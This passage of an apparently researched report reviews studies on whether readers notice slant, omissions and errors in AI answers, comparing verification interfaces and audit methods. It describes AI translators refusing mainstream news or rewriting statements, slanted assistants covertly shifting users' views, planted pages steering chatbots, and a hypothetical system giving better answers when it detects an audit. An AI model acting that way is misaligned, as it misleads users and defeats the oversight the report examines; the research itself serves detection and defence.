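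A summary had much more influence when people read it before the reviews than after, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, even if they had read the summary first. They were also less likely to feel they had enough information (80.6%, compared with 89.3% when the two agreed), which suggests that some had noticed the conflict. So showing people the sources can correct a slanted summary. But this experiment showed everyone the reviews, and most readers of AI answers never open the sources.

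### Slant in writing assistants

Some of the clearest evidence that people overlook political slant comes from research on writing assistants, which suggest words as a person types. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

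*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments by a team that included several of the same researchers. Across the 2,582 participants, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Scientific American reported that participants generally didn't consider the suggestions biased or notice that their views had changed.

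Unlike the studies of summaries, these experiments found both that people's attitudes changed and that they didn't notice the slant. These findings don't transfer directly to AI answers, though. People composing an argument may pay less attention to the slant of a suggestion than people reading an answer to learn something. Writing an argument may also help to persuade the writer.

### Do warnings help?

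Warning people that an AI is biased may not protect them. The researchers who tested the writing assistants told some people beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes.

In the book experiment, the warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. That difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so they don't prove that labels are useless. The labels didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good.

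A warning may work better when it gives people a reason to distrust a particular message. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about a policy discussed it with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. This warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. But ChatGPT was being used to correct a misconception, so the warned participants were more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

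Such a warning makes people trust an AI system less but doesn't help them tell which of its statements are slanted. Similarly, readers of the Chinese edition of Mike Meyer's book suspected cuts but had to ask him what was missing.

Knowledge of AI may help a little. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* found that people who knew more about AI were less affected by the slanted chatbots, but the link was weak. It was also only a correlation, so teaching people about AI might not make them less susceptible.

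Readers' own politics probably affect whether they notice a slant. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), people judged whether political statements used biased language, with or without visual cues to help them. They were worse at telling biased statements from unbiased ones when the statements matched their own politics, and this often mattered more than the cues. The statements weren't AI answers, but it seems likely that people who already agree with a slanted AI answer will often miss the slant too, and they are the least likely to look for a second opinion.

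Noticing a distortion doesn't always make people reject it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. AI help made the writers seem more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers were unusually well placed to judge these distortions because they knew what they thought. They objected to many of the distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after the researchers had pointed the distortions out.

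### Higher stakes and longer use

It is hard to say how well these results apply to decisions that people care about. The book experiment took about 11 minutes, and the stakes were low. Near the end, participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead, and between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Participants who barely wanted their book had little reason to study how the chatbot described it.

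Salvi and colleagues found that people kept promoted books about as often as books chosen without persuasion, and see this as evidence of real conviction. It shows that people didn't regret a promoted choice more than any other. But most people in every group valued their choice at less than a dollar, so the conviction can't have been very strong.

Some people changed their minds when the researchers revealed which books they had promoted. In the group with the basic persuading chatbot, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book now asked for the dollar instead. In the search group, the reveal made almost no difference. Learning that a chatbot had tried to persuade them apparently bothered people more than learning that a search page had put some books first.

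Salvi and colleagues note that they studied only e-books. Someone choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment would probably read more carefully and might also check other sources, which the researchers had asked participants not to do. Both would make detection more likely. However, a real advertiser could promote the products that best suit each customer, which would probably be more persuasive than promoting books at random. The researchers mention this possibility.

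Longer use could also make slant either harder or easier to notice. A person who has had months of good advice from a chatbot may trust it more and check it less. But they would also see many more of its answers, and so have more chances to spot a pattern. The experiment had no pattern to find because the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real campaign would promote the same company repeatedly, and a regular user might eventually notice that the chatbot keeps recommending one airline.

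To find out which effect is stronger, a study would have to follow people for months. Ideally, it would let them check other sources and involve decisions about their own money or health. It would also need to record when they first became suspicious, since people asked about bias only at the end might not have suspected it without the question. For political topics, it would have to measure in the same people both whether they noticed the slant and whether their opinions changed, as the book experiment did for shopping.

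### Censorship by a state

China requires AI companies to follow its political restrictions, and the effects are easy to see on famous subjects. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users and journalists asked it about the Tiananmen killings, and it declined to answer. On some sensitive subjects, people saw the beginning of an answer before an apology replaced it.

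People discovered this by asking about a topic they already knew the Chinese state censors. The Citizen Lab had used a more systematic version of the same method to find censorship rules in translation software. The method works only if the questioner knows what to ask about. Someone who asks about Chinese history in general may get a smooth account that leaves out the killings.

A refusal or a blank translation box shows the user that something is missing, but a polite answer that gives the government's version of events does not. To detect that slant, someone has to compare the answer with independent sources or ask models from other countries the same question.

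### Changes made by a developer

A company can change how its chatbot answers everyone by editing the instructions the model receives before each conversation. In 2025, this caused two public scandals for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May, its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the instructions. In July, Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change that, according to Shu and colleagues, permitted "politically incorrect" claims.

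Neither case required any skill to detect. Grok was replying publicly on the social network X, so thousands of people could see the same posts, and its claims about South Africa had nothing to do with what people had asked. If the instruction had affected only private answers to questions about South Africa, each user would have seen one plausible answer, with no way of knowing that others were getting the same slant. The instructions would have revealed the cause, but users normally can't see them.

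Developers can also introduce slant without specifying any particular claim. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes this in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*. Older translation software attempted to translate any text, however badly. When the project tested language models as translators, some refused to translate mainstream news articles because the stories conflicted with their developers' values. Others changed the tone. They could turn "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies", which might make an attack on the president read like a neutral remark. In more extreme cases, they rewrote Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin.

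Models also added comments. The GDELT Project gives the example of a Russian statement that the army will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis. A model might translate this and then add, as if it were part of the statement, that the claim is false and serves to justify an unprovoked invasion. The comment may be true, but a reader would think that the Russian government had admitted to lying. An analyst might well find this suspicious, because governments rarely say such things about themselves, whereas a softened insult looks much more ordinary.

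GDELT attributes at least some of these changes to the safety training and guardrails that AI companies use to prevent harmful text. The companies presumably didn't mean to falsify Kremlin statements. GDELT found the changes because it was testing translations and had the originals. It gives no counts, so it isn't clear how common the changes were, and newer models may or may not still make them.

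### Pages planted by outsiders

People who don't control an AI system can still influence its answers by publishing pages for it to find, and some of this is ordinary marketing. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 questions to four Chinese AI services and collected about 161,000 citations. Only 8.3% of the brands mentioned in the cited pages appeared in the answers. The number of different sources that mentioned a brand was the best predictor of whether it appeared.

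This is a correlation, and well-known brands naturally appear on more pages. But it gives companies a reason to spread their names across as many sites as possible. If an AI system treats repetition as evidence, ten pages written by one marketing agency may count for more than one independent test. Such pages have also become cheaper to produce. Zhen and colleagues cite an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) in which about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were written by AI.

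Propagandists can use the same technique. In 2025, researchers reported that leading chatbots sometimes repeated false stories from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that publishes enormous numbers of articles but has few human readers. They found this by asking about false stories they had already traced to the network. An ordinary user asking about the same events wouldn't have had a list of those stories to check the answers against.

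A planted page leaves more evidence than a secret instruction, because the page is public and the answer may link to it. But a reader who opens the link and only checks whether the page supports the answer won't notice the problem, because somebody wrote the page to support it. The reader also has to check who published the page and whether the other cited pages are independent of it.

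## Which designs help readers check an AI answer?

Readers catch more errors in an AI answer when the interface shows them the exact part of the source that bears on it, and fewer when a second AI explains why the answer is right. There is much less evidence that any design helps readers notice what an answer leaves out, because most designs select source text based on the answer.

The designs differ mainly in how much work they leave to the reader. With an ordinary link, the reader has to open a page, find the right passage and decide whether it supports the answer. Other designs find the passage for the reader, and some also indicate whether it supports the answer.

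### Passages or explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three ways to help readers check AI answers. They showed 162 Americans short answers that an AI model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had told the model to include some plausible errors. For example, one article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70%.

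Each person judged 15 answers with one kind of help. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard search method that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Elicit, a commercial research tool, shows similar passages. The third group couldn't open the article and saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

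| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

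The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but the explanation group was significantly worse than the others at spotting wrong answers. The last two rows of the table follow from the rows above. Suppose people accept a share *h* of the right answers and catch a share *d* of the wrong ones. Then

accuracy = 0.7*h* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation group, *d* is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%.

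The explanation group did almost as well overall because it accepted nearly every answer, and most were right. If only 5% of answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, this group would have had the best overall accuracy, at about 95%, while still missing 60% of the errors. A company that measured only overall accuracy could easily choose the design that leads readers to miss the most errors.

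The experiment was a harsh test of explanations. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. Participants who expected a check therefore mostly got an argument for the answer. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, which probably helped. An AI instructed to look for faults might do better.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), retrieved passages and AI explanations both helped people judge claims, and explanations were faster. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which the model highlighted the facts it had used. The 63 users took nearly 25% less time to check answers with highlights, but the highlights tended to make them believe that an answer was right.

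People who saw passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who had the whole article, probably because the three paragraphs didn't always contain enough evidence, especially for answers that were lists or summaries.

### Will people read evidence on the same screen?

Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the help, and replaced participants who skipped it too often. Their figures therefore describe only readers who opened the help. Most readers of AI answers never open a source, so a useful design also has to get them to open the help.

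*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people often looked at the evidence when it was already on the screen. The researchers asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a true-or-false verdict and stated its certainty as a percentage. Two boxes opened to show the documents behind the verdict.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate the energy that went into building it. The documents showed that this came from a distorted quotation. The original was describing badly placed windmills, and it added that a windmill at a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

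Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened either. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

The task probably explains part of the difference. Participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, so they were there to judge the AI. It was also wrong about half of the claims, which gave them good reason to be careful. Two documents in a box also take less work to check than six or seven web pages. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) has a similar limitation. It recorded how 12 students hovered over and clicked on references in nine AI products, but the researchers had told the students to evaluate each answer's accuracy. Someone who asks a chatbot about insomnia tablets gets no such instruction.

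Explanations reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%. But they didn't make people significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict, which happened about 36% of the time without an explanation and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type.

This seems to conflict with the CSIRO result, but the participants who got explanations in that study couldn't open the article. Warren and colleagues' explanations also pointed to specific parts of the documents. An explanation is probably less risky when readers can compare it with the source.

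Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that participants wouldn't judge the documents by reputation. They complained about this, and some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A product that shows extracts without naming the publisher would cause the same problem and make it harder for readers to recognise a page that a marketing agency had planted.

### Exact quotations

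A quotation can save the reader from opening the page if the words are really on it. A program can confirm this by searching the page for the exact words (*string matching*), as researchers did with the advisers' quotations in the debate experiments. Models can also learn to quote more. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) had a model write several replies to each question, ranked them by how much they quoted from a trusted collection such as Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer the replies that quoted most.

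String matching needs rules for ordinary editing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests systems that look for invented legal citations, lets an ellipsis replace words in the middle of a quotation but requires every visible word to appear in the court's opinion. This is sensible, but it adds another way for a genuine quotation to mislead. The invented insomnia page says, "The tablet group did not rate their sleep as any better." An answer could quote this as "The tablet group … rate their sleep as … better", which reverses the meaning but satisfies the rule, because every visible word is on the page and in the right order.

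A quotation can also be accurate but cover only part of a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and Commodore-Mensah, 2026) tested whether models could back up their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Most models attached quotations to more than 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0%, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

Suppose an answer includes the claim that the tablet helps *older* people fall asleep 11 minutes sooner, and supports it with the quotation "fell asleep 11 minutes sooner". The quotation is genuine but doesn't mention age. Readers can see this gap if they compare the quotation closely with the claim, but will miss it if they take the quotation as proof. String matching can't detect the gap because it only checks whether the quotation appears in the source.

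Sarkar and colleagues consider "supported" too crude a label. They propose marking each statement as a direct quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction or a conclusion that depends on an assumption. In their example of a company report, the revenue figure would get a different label from the conclusion that the company is doing well. These labels could help readers find sentences where the model has changed the emphasis or added a judgement that isn't in the source. This is only a proposal, and they warn that almost any inference rests on some unstated assumption. It may therefore be hard to find a small set of labels that readers can use.

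### Links from each phrase to its source

Readers who open a page still have to find the relevant part. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes an interface that finds it for them. It shows the summary and the source side by side, and when the reader hovers over a phrase in the summary, it highlights the matching passage in the source. Subtitles also accompany the original, but they don't show viewers which words to compare.

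GPT-4 wrote the summary, then split it into small claims and linked each claim to a passage. Doctors checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 with minor differences in meaning, and 12 incorrect.

In one example, the summary of a patient's medical record said that the doctor had requested extra tests to monitor her blood pressure, but the linked passage said that her blood pressure was stable. The link leads straight to that line, which a patient might otherwise have trouble finding in a page of medical abbreviations.

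The researchers tested the design on 20 people, using medical notes and summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors. People with the links answered 70% of the questions correctly and took 1.8 minutes on average. Without the links, they answered 12.5% correctly and took 2.9 minutes. The questions were deliberately tricky, and people had to select every correct option out of five, so the 12.5% doesn't show how often people normally catch errors. When doctors had corrected the summaries beforehand, people scored 90% with links and 75% without, and the difference wasn't significant.

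People were about equally confident with and without the links, even though their scores on the faulty summaries were very different. Putting the source next to the summary wasn't enough by itself, and people who missed the errors had little sense that they were doing badly.

A wrong link could also mislead readers by making a false claim look supported. Preventing this takes time. Doctors needed 10 to 25 minutes to check one summary of about 150 words, its links and a source of about 300 words.

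### Claims laid beside evidence

For a research question, one matching passage may not be enough, because different papers may disagree. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, built an interface that collects the evidence on both sides of a claim. It works in several steps:

1. The reader clicks on a sentence in the answer, and the interface splits it into separate claims.
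2. For each claim, coloured bars show how many extracts from the cited papers support it and how many contradict it. They also distinguish a paper's own findings from findings it reports from elsewhere.
3. The reader can open any extract in its original paper, with a short explanation of how it relates to the claim.
4. If the extract relies on another paper, the reader can often open extracts from that one too.

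The extracts come from all the papers that the answer cites, because those attached to other sentences often contain relevant evidence.

Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, tried attribution gradients and a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. They spent ten minutes with each, examining one claim from an AI answer, and then rewrote the claim from memory. An outside expert who didn't know which interface they had used gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.0 with attribution gradients and 2.9 with the chatbot. The claims rewritten after using attribution gradients were also significantly more faithful to the evidence and more often correct.

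Eight rewritten claims included evidence from both sides, and people using attribution gradients wrote six of them. For all six, they had looked at the contradicting extracts. One participant said that with the chatbot, they had to think of the opposing questions themselves.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for a longer conversation about several papers. A model extracts the papers' claims in advance. When the user asks a question, the system writes an answer, splits it into claims and compares these with the relevant claims from the papers. Matching claims appear on teal cards. Relevant claims missing from the answer appear on red cards under the heading "Claims omitted from answer", and a bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

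In a test of PaperTrail, 26 people in research jobs at NASA edited AI-written drafts about plans for human missions to Mars. Each person did one task with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that showed the source passage behind a sentence. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22), but the study didn't find that they edited its text more. On a scale where 1 means keeping the whole draft unchanged, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

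This measure counts how much people edited, not whether they corrected mistakes, so rewriting a good paragraph affects it far more than fixing one wrong number. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. People found PaperTrail less usable, and those who rated it lower on usability tended to trust the model less (a correlation of 0.73). Some of the distrust may have been irritation with a slow, cluttered interface.

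Participants also had limited time. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question, and the researchers suggested finishing each task in about 20 minutes. One participant said the time pressure had made them depend on the AI more.

The difference in tasks may explain why attribution gradients seemed more helpful. The students only had to examine one claim, with evidence the researchers had prepared, while the NASA staff had to improve a 300-word draft. Ordinary readers are probably more like the NASA staff, because they usually want to use an answer, not just check it. Attribution gradients were also too slow to use in existing products.

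### What matching evidence can't show

Most of these designs start with the answer and look for evidence about it, so they can miss what the answer leaves out. The sentence-by-sentence audits of AI answers have the same limitation.

Suppose the four sentences about the insomnia tablet were scattered through a 20-page paper, and the answer gave only the 11 minutes. A program searching for passages that match the answer would probably return three paragraphs about people falling asleep sooner. The note about who paid for the trial might be on the last page, and nothing in the answer would lead the program to it. A reader could check an exact quotation and a correct link for every phrase in the answer and still not learn who funded the trial.

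Attribution gradients reduce the problem because they also search for contradictions. If the answer claimed that the tablet improves sleep, attribution gradients could find the sentence reporting that the tablet group didn't rate their sleep as any better. They probably wouldn't identify the funder, because the funder's identity doesn't contradict the answer, and they couldn't find five unfavourable trials that the answer didn't cite. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence shown inherits any bias in the answer's choice of sources.

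### Designs that look for omissions

A design that reveals omissions has to start from something other than the answer, such as the source or the user's question. *Traceable Text* includes a simple version in which readers can hold down a key to highlight every source passage linked to the summary. The unhighlighted text may contain something the summary omits.

In one of Kambhamettu and colleagues' examples, the summary says that a patient's examination was mostly normal apart from a heart sound, while the source also records a blood pressure of 148/74. If no phrase in the summary linked to that reading, it would stay unhighlighted. The reader would still have to recognise that it might matter, when many of the details around it can reasonably be left out of a summary. The experiment didn't measure whether people found omissions this way.

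*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a more selective design for lawyers choosing between two AI summaries of a witness's testimony. The program has a list of key facts, each with its place in the testimony. It shows the summaries side by side and marks the facts that neither contains. Lawyers don't have to read a long transcript to find these omissions, but they can miss an omission if the fact isn't on the list.

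A list made by an AI may share the summary's blind spots, as Copilot's did with the *Milindapañha*.

PaperTrail's red cards depend on the model extracting a claim from the paper and then judging it relevant to the user's question, and either step can fail. In tests of extraction, the model recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts and 62% of those in a dataset that another model had produced. The model might not judge a trial's funder relevant to "Does this tablet work?", although the funder affects how far a reader should trust the result. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured trust and editing but not whether people noticed the omissions shown on the cards.

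Listing the pages that an AI retrieved but didn't cite could reveal some one-sided choices of sources. For ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, the list would have about 16 pages per answer. Most would probably be duplicates or irrelevant, and few readers would open them, so the list would be more useful if it marked the pages that disagreed with the answer. It couldn't include pages that the search never found. No study appears to have tested such a list on readers.

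A separate search for opposing evidence could find some of those pages. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest this for a future version of attribution gradients but haven't built it. It resembles giving the reader a second adviser. When the advisers were human, a second one helped people judge stories they couldn't read. Irons and colleagues mention earlier work in which explanations that gave the case for and against a claim seemed to reduce overreliance but not eliminate it. But always presenting two sides could make a fringe view look as well supported as a settled finding.

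AI systems have so far been unreliable at finding omissions for the reader. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as checkers of AI-written clinical notes. The models were worse at detecting omissions than errors, and five kinds of fix, such as rewording the instructions or taking a vote across several runs, didn't make them good enough to use.

People may not have the same imbalance between catching omissions and catching factual errors. The paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Physicians know what a message should contain, so patients would probably catch fewer omissions.

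*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tries a less direct method, which changes the source instead of searching the summary. To test whether a summary reports who paid for the insomnia trial, a program could replace "The tablet's maker" with "A university" in the source. A language model then calculates how likely the same summary would be with each version:

log *p*(summary | original source) − log *p*(summary | altered source)

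A summary that names the maker as the funder fits the original much better, so the difference is large. If the difference is close to zero, the summary probably doesn't mention the funder. The method became much less reliable when researchers reworded the text without changing its meaning, which suggests that it partly detects shared wording rather than shared facts. Someone also has to decide which facts to test.

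### The designs compared

In the table below, "tested" means an experiment with readers supports the entry. The other entries are inferences from how the designs work. The tested entries apply only to people who use the design, and in most of the experiments, researchers told participants to check the answer.

| Design | Added falsehood | Altered fact | Omission | Changed tone or emphasis | One-sided choice of sources |
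|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the whole source | Yes, if opened (tested) | Yes, if opened (tested) | Only if the reader keeps reading | Partly | No |
| Retrieved passages | Yes (tested) | Yes (tested) | Rarely | Partly | No |
| Verified quotations | Partly | If the quotation includes the fact | No | Partly | No |
| Labels for the kind of support | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Links from each phrase (*Traceable Text*) | Yes (tested) | Yes (tested) | Possibly, from unhighlighted text | Partly | No |
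| Attribution gradients | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if cited papers contradict the answer (tested) | Partly | No |
| PaperTrail | Yes | Yes | If the system extracts the claim and finds it relevant | Rarely | No |
| AI explanation alone | Often not (tested) | Often not (tested) | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| List of key facts | No | Sometimes | If the fact is on the list | No | No |
| List of unused sources | No | No | No | No | Partly |
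| Separate search for opposing evidence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Partly |

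## Can a few checkers protect everyone else?

A few checkers can protect other readers if everyone reads the same text. Readers of a printed translation do, but people who ask an AI system the same question often get different answers. Checkers can make up for much of this variation with software that asks a system the same questions thousands of times, although the answers it collects may not match the ones people get.

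### The arithmetic of relying on others

Hardly anyone tests their own tap water, and it is usually safe because somebody else does. The same could be true of AI answers. Suppose that *n* people read the same distorted text. Each of them opens the source with probability *c*, sees the distortion there with probability *q*, and reports it to the others with probability *s*. One reader then raises the alarm with probability *cqs*, and all *n* readers fail to do so with probability (1 − *cqs*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them reports the distortion is

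*P* = 1 − (1 − *cqs*)ⁿ.

Suppose *c* is 1%, *q* is 50% and *s* is 10%. Of 10,000 people who read one edition of a book, about 100 open the source, 50 see the distortion and five report it, so *P*, the chance of at least one report, is about 99%. With a single reader, *P* is 0.05%. A subtle omission is harder to see even with the source open. If *q* is 5%, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 readers reports it is 39%.

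| Readers of the same text | Chance of a report if *q* = 50% | Chance of a report if *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

These inputs are only illustrative. The 1% matches how often people in the Pew data clicked on a source in an AI Overview, but *q* and *s* are guesses.

The formula also assumes that readers act independently, which probably makes it too optimistic. Suppose every checker would notice the same half of all distortions and miss the other half, perhaps because nobody thinks to ask who paid for a trial. The average *q* is still 50%, but *P* can't rise above 50% however many people read the text. Readers may also check a popular text less because they assume somebody else has done it. And a report of a distortion doesn't always reach the people who need it, as shown by how long the cut translation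 of *The Second Sex* stayed in use.

### The same question, different answers

Researchers often use the Jaccard index to measure how much two answers' sources overlap. The index is the number of sources that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two answers that each cite six websites score 0.5 if they share four, and 0.33 if they share three.

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent three AI search services 200 questions on each of three subjects (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) every day for nine days. Two answers to the same question had a median overlap in cited websites of about 0.3 for Google's Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. SearchGPT and Perplexity cited exactly the same sites in 3% to 8% of comparisons, and Gemini almost never did.

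Changes to the web can't explain much of this variation. Sielinski also repeated the running questions every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for many pages to change, and the citations still varied. He works for a commercial vendor, IQRush, but other research gives similar figures. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared answers from four services given within 24 hours of each other and found average overlaps of 0.32 to 0.43.

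Asta, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature for researchers, also varied in the sources it cited. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) compares the reports Asta wrote when asked the same questions twice. For one question, 21 of the 22 references in the first report appeared again in the second. For another, only 13 of 38 did.

Different citations don't always mean different content. Jiang and colleagues found that repeated ChatGPT runs often retrieved different pages from the same websites. *Ask Again* (2026) compared the lists that AI systems gave to repeated questions, using a score that is 1 for identical lists. When ChatGPT ran the same search both times, its two lists scored 0.82 on average if it cited the same sites and 0.77 if it cited different ones. The lists were therefore only slightly less alike when the sites changed, and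 they varied even when the sites stayed the same.

Most of the variation in Reddit Answers' responses came from which posts the system retrieved. Goyal and colleagues found that asking the same question again produced either the same evidence or substantially different evidence, with little in between. Answers that drew on small communities were much less stable, and these communities probably also have the fewest readers who could catch a mistake.

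This makes it hard to say what *n* is for an AI answer. It can be more than one, because a mistake that a model learned in training may turn up in many answers in different words. But it is usually far below the number of people who ask. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the insomnia tablet and one answer in 20 says it brings sleep 41 minutes sooner instead of 11. Then 500 people get the false number, and the chance that at least one of them reports it is 22%, compared with 99% if everyone had received it.

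A report of an error is also harder to confirm. Anyone who repeats the question to check will get an answer without the error 19 times out of 20. They may decide that the first person misread the answer, or that the company has already fixed the error.

### When slant looks like scattered errors

Now suppose the system consistently favours the tablet's maker. Three readers complain about different answers: one gave 41 minutes, one left out who paid for the trial, and one cited only favourable trials. Each mistake could easily be a slip. The slant becomes visible only if somebody collects the complaints and notes who benefits from each mistake.

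If mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the maker, at least 15 out of 20 would help it only about 2% of the time. Such a result still wouldn't prove slant, because people may complain more about errors that flatter a company than those that harm it.

Variation between answers can alert readers to errors. Someone who asks twice and gets 11 minutes and then 41 knows that something is wrong without opening a source, which can't happen with a printed book. But asking again only exposes errors that appear in some answers and not others, and a system instructed to favour the maker will probably do so both times.

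### Asking thousands of times

Software can collect far more answers than any group of readers could compare. Sielinski's ten-minute runs produced nearly 15,000 answers in about four hours, and Xu and colleagues ran more than 55,000 Google searches. Nobody could have done this with translated books, which take weeks to read and cost thousands of dollars to check.

An auditor who checks every answer and reports every distortion they find has a *c* and an *s* of 100%. With the inputs above, only one reader in 1,000 both opens the source and would report a problem, so one audited answer is as useful for detection as 1,000 answers read by ordinary readers. If one answer in 20 contains a distortion and the auditor notices half of these, checking 200 answers gives a 99% chance of finding at least one distortion.

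Auditors can also detect slant by collecting many answers, but they have to allow for chance. In one batch of 200 questions about running gear, 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations went to Tom's Guide and 6.0% to Runner's World. Sielinski estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the collected answers and measuring how much the result changes. The plausible range was 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and 4.0% to 8.0% for Runner's World. Because these ranges overlap, an auditor who ran the questions only once could easily accuse OpenAI of a preference that didn't exist.

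### What an audit can miss

Audits can miss distortion in personalised answers. Xu and colleagues ran each search in a fresh browser with no history, from a single location in Virginia. This made the results easier to compare, but most people search with a history and many are signed in. A chatbot that draws on earlier conversations could give a user an answer that no auditor would receive. If a company promoted the insomnia tablet only to people over 65, auditors who never posed as an older person would miss it.

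Auditors can create artificial users, but the work grows quickly. Five age groups, 50 states and four political leanings make 1,000 combinations, and asking 200 questions as each user would produce 200,000 answers. Volunteers could instead share the answers they actually get, as people let Pew track their browsing. That would cover personalised answers but expose the volunteers' questions.

The answers an auditor gets can even depend on how the auditor reaches the system. Companies let programs query their models directly, which is simpler than having software use a website, but earlier research found that the answers differ from those on the website. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, therefore had their software type questions into the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

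A system might also behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test. Google already treats suspected bots differently by showing them CAPTCHAs. Xu and colleagues' program hid a browser setting that would have identified it as automated, typed with random pauses, and retried up to 20 times when it met a CAPTCHA. A company that can recognise an audit well enough to block it could also give it better answers. Xu and colleagues' results don't suggest that Google did so, since they found many unsupported claims. A company could also fix only the answers to an audit's published questions.

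Audits also go out of date. Xu and colleagues finished collecting answers on 21 April 2026. In May, Google announced changes that could fundamentally alter how its search results appear to British users, according to the UK regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

Citations also change without any announcement from the companies. *What Drives AI Citations?* examined why AI systems cite some pages of a website more than others. Within a two-week period, about two-thirds of this variation was repeatable. Ten weeks later, the share that persisted was 29% for Gemini, 14% for ChatGPT and zero for Perplexity. A yearly audit would miss most of these changes, so audits would have to run continuously and would need ongoing funding.

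### Records and access

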